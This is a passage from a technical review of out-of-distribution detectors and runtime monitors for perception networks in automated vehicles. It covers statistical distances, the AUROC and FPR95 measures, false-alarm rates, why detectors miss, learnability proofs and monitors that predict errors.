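where $t_i$ is the text vector for known class $i$. An object that matches none of the known classes gets a low score. The length $\lVert v\rVert$ matters because the scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily without it. The developers can calculate the text vectors in advance, so the car doesn't have to run CLIP.

Text can also describe whole scenes. Hodge and colleagues mention a monitor that compares camera images with descriptions such as clear, bright and open roads, and flags images that deviate from them.

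### Statistical distances over a window

SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, compares a whole group of recent inputs with the training data. For any feature, such as brightness, let $F(v)$ be the share of training values up to $v$, and $G(v)$ the share of recent values up to $v$. Two of the distances it uses are

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_v |F(v)-G(v)|, \qquad W = \int |F(v)-G(v)|\,dv.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $D_{\text{KS}}$ is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the area between them. If 30% of training images but 75% of recent ones have a brightness below 50, $D_{\text{KS}}$ is at least 0.45.

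The developer has to choose the group size and the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) chose both for classifiers trained on data from a simulated car driven in a safe, moderate or dangerous style. They calculated that they needed 91 samples to distinguish the distributions reliably, and used groups of 120 to allow a margin, which is four seconds at 30 frames per second. For one classifier, the average $D_{\text{KS}}$ was 0.083 for misclassified data and 0.019 for correctly classified data. They set the initial threshold from the distances of misclassified data, then raised it in small steps to reduce false alarms.

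The test compared batches in which every output was wrong with batches in which 80% were right, so it gives no miss rate for a batch in between, such as one with half its outputs wrong, which could also be dangerous. The trade-off between caught failures and false alarms was much worse with the dangerous driving style than with the moderate one.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied a similar test to single images of traffic signs. They compared the pixel values in each colour channel with those of training images from the predicted class, and calculated a p-value for each channel by repeated resampling. Their formula flags an image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower, but they also write that all three channels must deviate. If the p-values are valid, the false-alarm rate could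 be as high as 3% under the formula, but at most 1% if all three channels must deviate.

They then entered the flag into a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of related events, for a convoy of automated cars. In otherwise normal conditions, the flag raised the probability of a critical perception failure from 4% to 54%. But two of the eight flagged examples were correctly classified signs, and ten examples in total are far too few to estimate SafeML's error rates, so the 54% is not a measured probability of failure. Such a test could easily flag many normal images, because a single image usually has a narrower range of colours than a whole class.

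### Checks of position and sensor limits

A detector can also work without the network, by comparing a satellite position with a map, or readings for rain, light and speed with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). Developers can often measure the error rates of such checks directly. If a satellite receiver's errors perpendicular to a border follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 m, a single reading wrongly places the car inside the border 16% of the time when it is 5 m outside, but only about 0.003% of the time when it is 20 m outside. These checks only cover conditions that someone thought of beforehand and found a sensor for.

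Simple checks can also cover disturbances that the statistical scores miss. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors for a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. A Mahalanobis score worked best when the signals arrived late, a simpler distance when their scale was wrong, and a histogram score when they had a constant offset. None fully met the requirements for these disturbances, even with the threshold tuned separately for each one. The researchers recommend adding system-level plausibility checks for all three.

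### Scoring objects and pixels

An object detector needs a score for each box. Kösel and colleagues compute theirs from the features at the centre of each detected object, so, like a confidence score, it can't reveal an object the detector missed. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of objects in a frame. If a frame contains 20 known objects and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%, assuming the false alarms are independent.

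In segmentation, the network assigns a class to every pixel, and a common score is the entropy of each pixel's class probabilities. The software then needs a rule for raising an alarm, such as a minimum area of suspicious pixels. Per-pixel results can be misleading about safety. If an unknown vehicle covers 99,000 pixels and a child in an unfamiliar costume covers 1,000, a detector that flags only the vehicle catches 99% of the OOD pixels but misses the child.

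### AUROC and FPR95

Benchmarks mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from other datasets or classes, and measure how well the score separates them. The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random ordinary input scores higher than a random OOD input:

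$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{OOD}})\bigr)$$

AUROC counts a pair as half correct when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs get the same score. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. The value doesn't depend on which class the tester calls positive.

The meaning of FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, depends on which class is treated as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats the in-distribution class as positive. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector accepts, so FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, treats anomalies as positive, so FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at a miss rate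 of 5%.

Depending on the paper, FPR95 is either a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, and a reader who confuses the two would enter a false-alarm rate where the risk estimate needs a miss rate. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted, which is a miss rate, yet describes it as a measure of false alarms. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, as well as papers that don't state which one they use. All FPR95 values below are miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

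### Results on driving data and photographs

Kösel and colleagues compared out-of-distribution detectors on the nuScenes driving data and counted nine object classes as unknown. They used two versions of the same lidar object detector, one that divides space into small boxes (voxels) and one that divides it into vertical columns (pillars).

| OOD detector | FPR95, voxels | AUROC, voxels | FPR95, pillars | AUROC, pillars |
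|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.6% | 88.9% | 46.0% | 90.4% |
| ODIN | 48.6% | 87.8% | 56.5% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 82.2% | 89.2% | 78.8% |
| Training with rescaled objects | 37.0% | 89.0% | 66.7% | 84.2% |
| Comparison with text (ALOOD) | 37.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 91.2% |

Even the best detector missed 37% of the unknown objects at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The method in the fourth row trains a classifier on known objects that it has shrunk or enlarged to imitate unknown ones. With voxels, it was slightly better than ALOOD, but with pillars it missed two-thirds of the unknown objects. A developer who changes the object detector therefore has to test the OOD detector again.

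The energy score did worst on this data, but it did better on photographs. Burapacheep and Li compared detectors using a network trained on ImageNet. The energy score's FPR95 averaged 38% on three sets of images clearly different from ImageNet's, compared with 51% for the maximum softmax probability. On NINCO, whose images are more similar to ImageNet's, softmax did better, with 57% compared with 61% for energy. ViM, which combines features with output scores, had an FPR95 of 25% on the clearly different images and 62% on NINCO.

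Such reversals are common. Liu and Qin found that no earlier method ranked in the top three on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Three years later, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports that several established methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets.

### Why neither measure fits the risk equation

The detection rates $d_f$ and $d_o$ in the risk equation both depend on the deployed system's threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that reject half of all ordinary inputs. Suppose a detector catches nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything above that. Its AUROC is 99%, but it is useless to an operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, several detectors had useful AUROCs for certain anomalies but performed poorly at a fixed threshold.

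FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, but its value depends on which OOD images the tester chose. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed this with two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP is itself a network, designed to become less certain as inputs get further from its training data. The table shows each detector's miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| OOD images | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, missed | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, missed |
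|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects and animals) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (rooms and buildings) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

ODIN's miss rate was twelve times as high on house numbers as on Tiny ImageNet. If a developer used these miss rates for $1-d_o$ in the stop-sign example, where $p_o = 0.0005$, the contribution from outside the ODD would be between 0.00002 and 0.00025. To choose a value in that range, the developer would have to know how often each kind of OOD input occurs in operation. ODIN would miss 9% of OOD inputs if nine in ten resembled Tiny ImageNet and the rest resembled house numbers, and 46% if the proportions were reversed.

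Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. A detector can have a perfect AUROC even if a tiny error in the threshold would ruin its performance. They propose plotting the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves. A low value means a wide range of thresholds would work. The measure helps in choosing a detector, but it doesn't give a miss rate either. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP scores better than ODIN on the new measure, although ODIN missed less than a third as many images at the same false-alarm rate.

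### What to report instead

A risk assessor needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the deployed threshold, with a separate miss rate for each kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues likewise ask for requirements that state both rates as numbers rather than demand "a robust OOD detector". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that testers must use the same threshold for all test sets and must not choose it using the OOD images in the final test. They set it using CIFAR-100 images and then tested on the other three sets. At that threshold, ODIN missed between 0.5% and 17% of the OOD images, but it also rejected 19.6% of ordinary images. SNGP missed between 0.8% and 3.2% and rejected 16.2%.

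Each rate also needs a confidence interval. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 200 independent cases of heavy rain, 20 of 50 unknown objects and none of 50 dirty lenses. The miss rates are 15%, 40% and 0%, with 95% intervals of about 10% to 21%, 26% to 55% and 0% to 7%. Pooling the results would give a miss rate of 17%, which matches none of the three and would change if the tester had recorded more rain.

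Even then, a miss rate for heavy rain gives a value for $d_f$ only if the tester measured it on images that the network got wrong.

### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but a camera that records 10 frames per second produces 36,000 frames per hour. If nearly all of them are normal, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. How many of its alarms are true depends on the share $\pi$ of frames that are OOD, the share $d$ of those that it catches, and the false-alarm rate $f$:

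$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1 frame in 10,000 is OOD and the detector catches 80% of those, the share is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.8}{0.0001 \times 0.8 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0016.$$

In an hour, the detector would catch about three OOD frames and raise 1,800 false alarms, so only about 0.16% of its alarms would be true. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this because neither depends on how rare OOD inputs are.

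For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 1 in 12,500 while the detector still caught 80% of the OOD frames. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about 37,400 independent normal frames from many separate drives, with no false alarms.

Kösel and colleagues' results on real driving data show the same effect. The researchers also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are true across all levels of detection. With voxels, ALOOD's value was 21.5%, despite an AUROC of 90.2%. When they treated the known objects as positive instead, the value was 99.8%, because almost all the objects were known.

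### What smoothing over time gains and costs

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames before the system reacts. Suppose the software divides the video into half-second blocks of five frames and raises an alarm if at least three frames in a block are flagged. If errors in successive frames were independent, the false-alarm rate per block would be about 0.12%, or about eight false alarms per hour instead of 1,800. The detector would catch 94% of blocks in which all five frames are OOD. If 1 block in 10,000 were OOD, about 7.5% of alarms would be true.

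However, errors in successive frames tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the detector errs in either all five frames or none, and the rates per block remain 5% and 80%. Most detectors probably fall between these extremes, and where a given detector falls can be measured only on recorded drives.

Smoothing also delays the alarm. At 10 frames per second, the three-of-five rule takes at least 0.2 seconds to trigger after the first OOD frame, and an object visible in only two frames never triggers it. Farhad and colleagues' four-second batches cause a much longer delay. If conditions change halfway through a batch, the change may become detectable only at the end of the next batch, six seconds later. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 83 m in that time.

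Long windows are better suited to gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. Each frame from the farm may look normal, but the distribution of frames over a day can differ clearly from the training data. A system may therefore need both a fast detector and a slow one. Testers should run each detector on complete drives, with the smoothing switched on, and measure the share of events missed, false alarms per hour and the delay before an alarm.

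## Why out-of-distribution detectors miss

A stricter threshold helps little when OOD inputs get the same scores as ordinary ones. Suppose that this is true of a share $q$ of all OOD inputs. At a false-alarm rate of $f$, the detector catches only a share $f$ of these, so its overall miss rate is at least

$$q\,(1-f).$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $f = 0.05$, the detector misses at least 28.5% of OOD inputs. The strict target discussed with the risk equation allowed a monitor to miss at most one ODD exit in 1,000, which requires $q$ to be about 0.001 or less.

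Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such overlap is unavoidable for detectors that use a classifier's features or confidence. A classifier is trained only to tell its known classes apart. Its features capture the properties of an input that helped with this task, and its confidence measures how clearly one known class fits better than the rest. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

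### Features that the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test images correctly. They then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

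In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) looked for the visual patterns behind a detector's decisions. For images that a network classified as dolphins, an energy detector relied heavily on patterns they describe as dolphin-like skin and a wavy sea surface. The detector accepted images whose patterns resembled those in real dolphin photographs, including one image that was out-of-distribution.

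To estimate how much of this error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, although a real detector would never have the OOD images to train on. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images: Textures (surface patterns), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are related to ImageNet's but don't overlap with them. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ordinary images from OOD ones.

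"Irreducible" is a little too strong a word for the oracle's remaining error. The oracle was a linear classifier, so it could only draw a flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might separate more images. The limit also applies only to features from the network's last layer. The image itself still shows a dog, and a separate network trained on more kinds of animals could recognise it.

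Benchmarks count every missed OOD input equally, but the risk from a miss depends on what the machine does with the output. A car that mistakes a dog for a cat would probably brake anyway, so the miss would add no risk. If the car mistook the dog for a shadow, the miss would hide a safety-related failure.

### Directions that matter for only one kind of input

Even when the features contain the relevant difference, a detector may give it too little weight. Suppose a network describes each image with 100 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar images. An unfamiliar object shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations and leaves the other 99 unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector that used only the shifted feature would miss about 2% of such objects. The Mahalanobis score would miss about 70%, because it adds up the squared deviations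 of all 100 features, and ordinary variation in the other 99 largely hides the shift.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by computing the Mahalanobis score from only the most useful directions in the feature space, which they selected using the OOD images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the most useful directions differed from one OOD set to another. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

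Some detectors, such as ViM and a variant called relative Mahalanobis, estimate the useful directions from ordinary images alone. On the vision transformers, these two improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score and were sometimes worse. A developer who instead selects features with a set of OOD images will measure a low miss rate on that set. That rate is weak evidence about other kinds of input, so it can't serve as $d_o$ for every exit from the ODD.

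### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Another weakness of confidence scores is that a network can have low confidence in its label for an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a keyboard next to a cup, but the label names only one. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less confident on these images than on other ImageNet images. Confidence-based scores separated these multi-object images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

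Networks trained on ImageNet were often confident about images of striped surfaces, which belong to none of its classes. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors did about as well as chance on these images. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Ambiguous images also count toward the false-alarm limit. If the detector may reject 5% of ordinary inputs, and 4% of ordinary inputs are ambiguous and score lower than every OOD input, the developer must set the threshold so that only another 1% of ordinary inputs fall below it. The detector then accepts more of the OOD inputs.

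For a risk estimate, though, an alarm on an ambiguous image isn't necessarily a mistake. The network is more likely to be wrong about such an image, and if it is, the alarm counts towards $d_f$. A score that is poor at identifying which distribution an input came from may still be useful for detecting failures inside the ODD. The confident mistakes are still a problem for a risk estimate.

### When a better model of the data makes a worse detector

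*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that generative models' likelihoods alone can't identify inputs like the training data, even though these models don't depend on a classifier and so avoid its particular weaknesses. The best-known example involved models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) later measured an AUROC of 6.9% for one such model, Glow, which means that the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in 93% of pairs.

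Reversing Glow's score would give an AUROC of 93% on house numbers but would lower it from 54.2% to 45.8% on photographs of faces, which is worse than chance, so the reversed score would not be a usable detector.

The 2018 paper suggests that these models capture low-level statistics more than the content of an image. Li and colleagues illustrate a more general difficulty with an example in which each input is a single number. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow the same distribution but with mean 2. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives the highest likelihood to values near 0 and equal likelihood to −2 and 2. Its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives lower likelihoods to larger values and reaches 92%. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, that model's AUROC would drop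 to 8%, while the perfect model's would still be 86%.

Detection thus depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which the ordinary data don't show. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real image features. When they made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, its likelihood fell but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily.

Very unusual inputs can also have high likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent and followed standard normal distributions, the length of the image as a vector (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) would be close to 55 for almost every image, yet the most likely image would be all zeros. A detector that checked whether the length is typical would flag the all-zero image, but one that checked the average of the numbers would not. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality, like likelihood, depends on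 a choice of what to measure.

The details a model learns can also cause detection errors. In another of their examples, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. A model that learns how common each breed is will typically rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, although both are familiar.

Reconstruction errors can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion model, which learns to restore images from noise. It often accurately restored images from the Textures dataset, which it had never trained on, and its loss failed badly as an OOD score for them. The same model did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

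A common fix is to compare the likelihood under one model with the likelihood under another. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several versions of this method on images of house numbers at nine levels of brightness. One version had an AUROC of 91.3% at normal brightness but 29.6% when the images were a fifth as bright. Another had 99.5% on the darkest images but 31.2% on the brightest. A different kind of detector stayed between 94% and 99.3% at every level, so such large swings are avoidable. For a car that drives at dusk and at noon, the miss rate at one level of brightness would still be a poor guide to its average miss rate.

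### Wrong labels in the training data

Label errors can hide failures when they are in the test set, as the stop-sign calculation showed, and they can also damage the detector when they are in the training set. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested seven training methods meant to tolerate wrong labels. When they corrupted half of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, six of the methods still produced networks with accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%. The same six networks had AUROCs from 47.8% to 77.4% at telling CIFAR-100 images from similar unfamiliar ones, a difference that a developer who compared only the accuracies would have missed.

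Mao and colleagues trace the problem to ordinary images that the network misclassifies with low confidence. After training on correct labels with one method, DivideMix, the energy score separated misclassified images from OOD images with an AUROC of about 71%. After training on corrupted labels, the AUROC dropped to about 50%, even though the network made fewer errors.

A monitor should reject both errors and OOD images, so this overlap between them is less harmful to a risk estimate than it may seem, but it makes the alarms harder to interpret. A fleet operator who used them to estimate $p_o$ would count many ordinary errors as exits from the ODD. The overlap between OOD images and correctly classified images is more serious. In the hardest CIFAR-100 setting, when an OOD image was paired with a correctly classified, low-confidence image, the detector rated the OOD image as more familiar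 in about 70% of pairs. Any threshold that caught most of these OOD images would also reject many correct outputs.

Results with real labelling errors were mixed. On food photographs, the most accurate network also detected OOD images best, with an AUROC of 97.7%. On CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, higher accuracy did not always come with better detection. Some of the CIFAR-10 figures need checking, because five of the six methods have exactly the same AUROC for two sets of human labels, despite different accuracies. Most of the results also come from single training runs.

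Mao and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by creating artificial outliers near the class boundaries during training. On CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors, this raised one method's AUROC for images clearly different from the training data by 2.4 to 6.2 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Images similar to the training data remained harder to detect.

### Blind spots inside a familiar test set

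A test set can contain the right kind of OOD input and still omit the variations that a detector misses. Yoon and colleagues searched for such variations automatically by changing the colours of the test images, moving or rotating them, or generating new images of the same kind, and then finding the ones that each detector scored as most familiar. The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. CSI combines several scores based on features that a network learns without labels, and outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of other images.

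| Detector | Original test images | Worst colour changes | Worst shifts and rotations | Worst generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 95.3% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 89.2% | 76.1% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 48.4% | 74.7% | 16.9% |

The four detectors perform almost equally well on the original images. The search reveals large differences between them, but these depend on the type of image. When the OOD images were faces, even CSI's score fell from 89.0% to 48.4% on the worst generated images.

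These worst-case values cannot replace $1-d_o$ in the risk equation, because the images that a detector handles worst may almost never occur on the road. But the results show that a near-perfect score on a few thousand fixed images is weak evidence that the detector will work on all the variations a camera may record. A tester could use such a search to decide which conditions need more real data.

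### Ensembles, outlier data and larger networks

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, ensembles and related Bayesian methods, which flag inputs on which several plausible versions of a network disagree. With more training data, these versions become more alike and disagree less, even though OOD inputs are as common as before. The researchers demonstrated this by fitting a final layer with uncertain weights to fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

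This experiment is inconclusive for deep ensembles. Enough data largely fixes the weights of a single linear layer, but complete networks can agree on all ordinary inputs and still disagree elsewhere. In Young's example from the background section, no amount of data from one region reduced the uncertainty about another. The stronger objection to deep ensembles is that all members may lack the same feature. If every member has learned to recognise cats by features that dogs share, the members will agree about dogs.

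Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outliers}}$$

The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary images. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards equal probabilities for all classes on a collection of outliers. In Li and colleagues' test, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way detected most sets of unfamiliar classes better than before. It did no better on handwritten digits, probably because they looked so different from the photographs used as outliers. Its accuracy also fell on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions.

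In the risk equation, such a loss can cancel the gain in detection. Suppose that outlier exposure raises $d_f$ from 0.3 to 0.5 but also raises $p_f$ from 0.002 to 0.003. The share of demands with an unflagged failure then rises from 0.0014 to 0.0015, so the machine is slightly less safe despite the better detector.

Another option is to train the network with an additional class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the additional class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Developers can collect examples of other vehicles and animals for such a class, but they can't know whether the next unfamiliar object on the road will resemble those examples.

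Combining features with confidence helped on Textures but gave no consistent advantage on the other two sets. Using larger networks trained on more varied data helped more clearly. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum softmax probability missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-50, a common network trained on ImageNet alone. It missed 56% with DINOv2, a very large network first trained on unlabeled images from across the internet. On Textures, it missed 66% with ResNet-50 and 48% with DINOv2. Even for the largest network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%.

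Some of the improvement from larger training collections may come from overlap with the test images. Several of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Their AUROCs jumped, although their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. This overlap is a leak in the benchmark because the images were no longer unfamiliar, but similar exposure would help a real car if the training collection contained the unusual things the car encounters.

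### When detection can be learned at all

These experiments all concern particular detectors, but Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any method could succeed for every kind of OOD input. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary data, approaches the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever the OOD inputs are. They prove that no algorithm can do this if ordinary and OOD inputs can overlap.

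Suppose that grey, featureless images make up 1% of ordinary inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. If 0.1% of all inputs are OOD, 100,000 inputs include 999 ordinary grey images and 50 OOD ones, so a detector should accept grey images to minimise errors. If 10% are OOD, there are 900 ordinary grey images and 5,000 OOD ones, so it should reject them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule is right.

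Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extend the impossibility results to AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. They also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when OOD images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

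Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify further conditions under which detection is possible. One is that every ordinary input is at least a distance $\tau$ from every OOD input. The detector can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the region of ordinary inputs. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the two groups don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly.

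These conditions are hard to use in a safety case. The required amount of data can be enormous, since a region described by only 16 numbers, each divided into ten steps, has $10^{16}$ cells to fill. Many limits of an ODD also have no gap around them. If the ODD includes light rain but excludes heavy rain, images just inside the limit look almost the same as images just outside it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work better in practice than in theory because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, or because the inputs are average cases rather than worst cases. That is plausible, but an assessor would still have to show it for the inputs of a particular machine.

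Detectors can also miss a change because they discard information about the input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that when a detector reduces each input to a single score, different input distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. For example, if the score were an image's average brightness, a fleet could start recording entirely different scenes with the same distribution of brightness, and no test based on the scores would detect the change, however many images it used.

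*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit for software that resets its threshold using recent inputs without labels. Let $\pi$ be the share of recent inputs that are OOD and $\alpha$ the permitted false-alarm rate. In the worst case, the OOD inputs score exactly like the least familiar share $\alpha$ of ordinary ones. The share of OOD inputs that the software can be sure of catching is then at most

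$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that 100 of the last 1,000 inputs were OOD and the permitted false-alarm rate is 5%. Of the 900 ordinary inputs, 45 have equally low scores, for a total of 145. A harmless change in the scenery could have produced the same 145 low scores, and the software has no way to distinguish the two cases. To keep false alarms at 5% in the harmless case, it can flag only 50 of the 1,000 inputs. On average, these include 34 of the 100 OOD inputs, whereas the original threshold would have caught all of them. A car that adapts its threshold to avoid nuisance alarms could therefore stop flagging inputs that it should report.

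### Where detectors do work

The impossibility results rule out a detector that catches every kind of unfamiliar input, but many uses don't need one. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulator, a monitor detected all 92 changes to heavier rain. Large pre-trained networks and outlier data both improve detection of many kinds of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues themselves recommend training a classifier on many classes if a detector will be built on it.

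They also argue that developers should often make the network robust to changed conditions instead of detecting them. Developers train networks to give the same output in sunshine and in haze, so a well-trained network's output reveals little about the haze. This is harmless as long as the network still detects pedestrians. If haze starts to cause misses, a separate visibility sensor may give a better warning than the network's confidence.

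Tajwar and colleagues (2021) and Farquhar and Gal (2022), earlier critics whom Li and colleagues cite, suggested that detection might need to be tailored to specific shifts. This approach suits a risk estimate well because developers can list known dangers such as heavy rain, a dirty lens or a border crossing, collect examples of each, and measure how often the detector misses them. They can then count all other exits from the ODD as undetected, as Kläs and colleagues did with the satellite check.

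Suppose the known kinds make up 80% of all exits and the detectors catch 99% of those. Then $d_o$ is at least 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79, even if the detectors miss every other exit. This lower bound is not enough for the operator who kept $p_o$ down to 1 in 100,000 and needed a detection rate of 0.9. The known kinds would have to make up at least 91% of exits for equally good detectors to guarantee that rate. The operator would need records of past exits, including those that no detector flagged, to support the 91% figure.

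## Monitors that predict perception errors

A network can miss a clean stop sign at noon, and even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input would not flag the error, because nothing in the image is unfamiliar. The rate $d_f$ in the risk equation is the share of the network's failures that trigger an alarm, whatever their cause, so testers have to measure it on failures. Guérin and colleagues call the task of detecting these failures out-of-model-scope detection. The monitor should reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. Testers use labels to tell which outputs are wrong, so they don't have to decide which images count as OOD.

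### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could do this without building one because they knew which test images were OOD. They used two network designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and mixed the ordinary test images with one of nine sets of OOD images at a time, giving 54 combinations. Three sets showed unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or coarsened pictures, and three contained pictures altered slightly to fool the network. The perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors with unknown classes, and the median was lower with the other OOD images.

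Even 93% is too favorable, because the figure depends on how many OOD images the tester adds. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images, or 630 of 10,000. If the tester adds 10,000 images of unknown classes, the network must get them all wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the tester adds only 100, which is closer to how rare unknown objects are on most roads, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

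Brightened images add needless alarms because the network still classified 55.2% of them correctly at the brightness used in the experiment. With 10,000 of these images included, the perfect detector would catch 88% of all errors, but more than half of its alarms would be for correct outputs.

OOD tests are also a poor way to choose between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations and got different results for finding OOD images than for finding errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of feature values for each class's training images and flags anything outside these ranges. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but not the largest share of OOD images.

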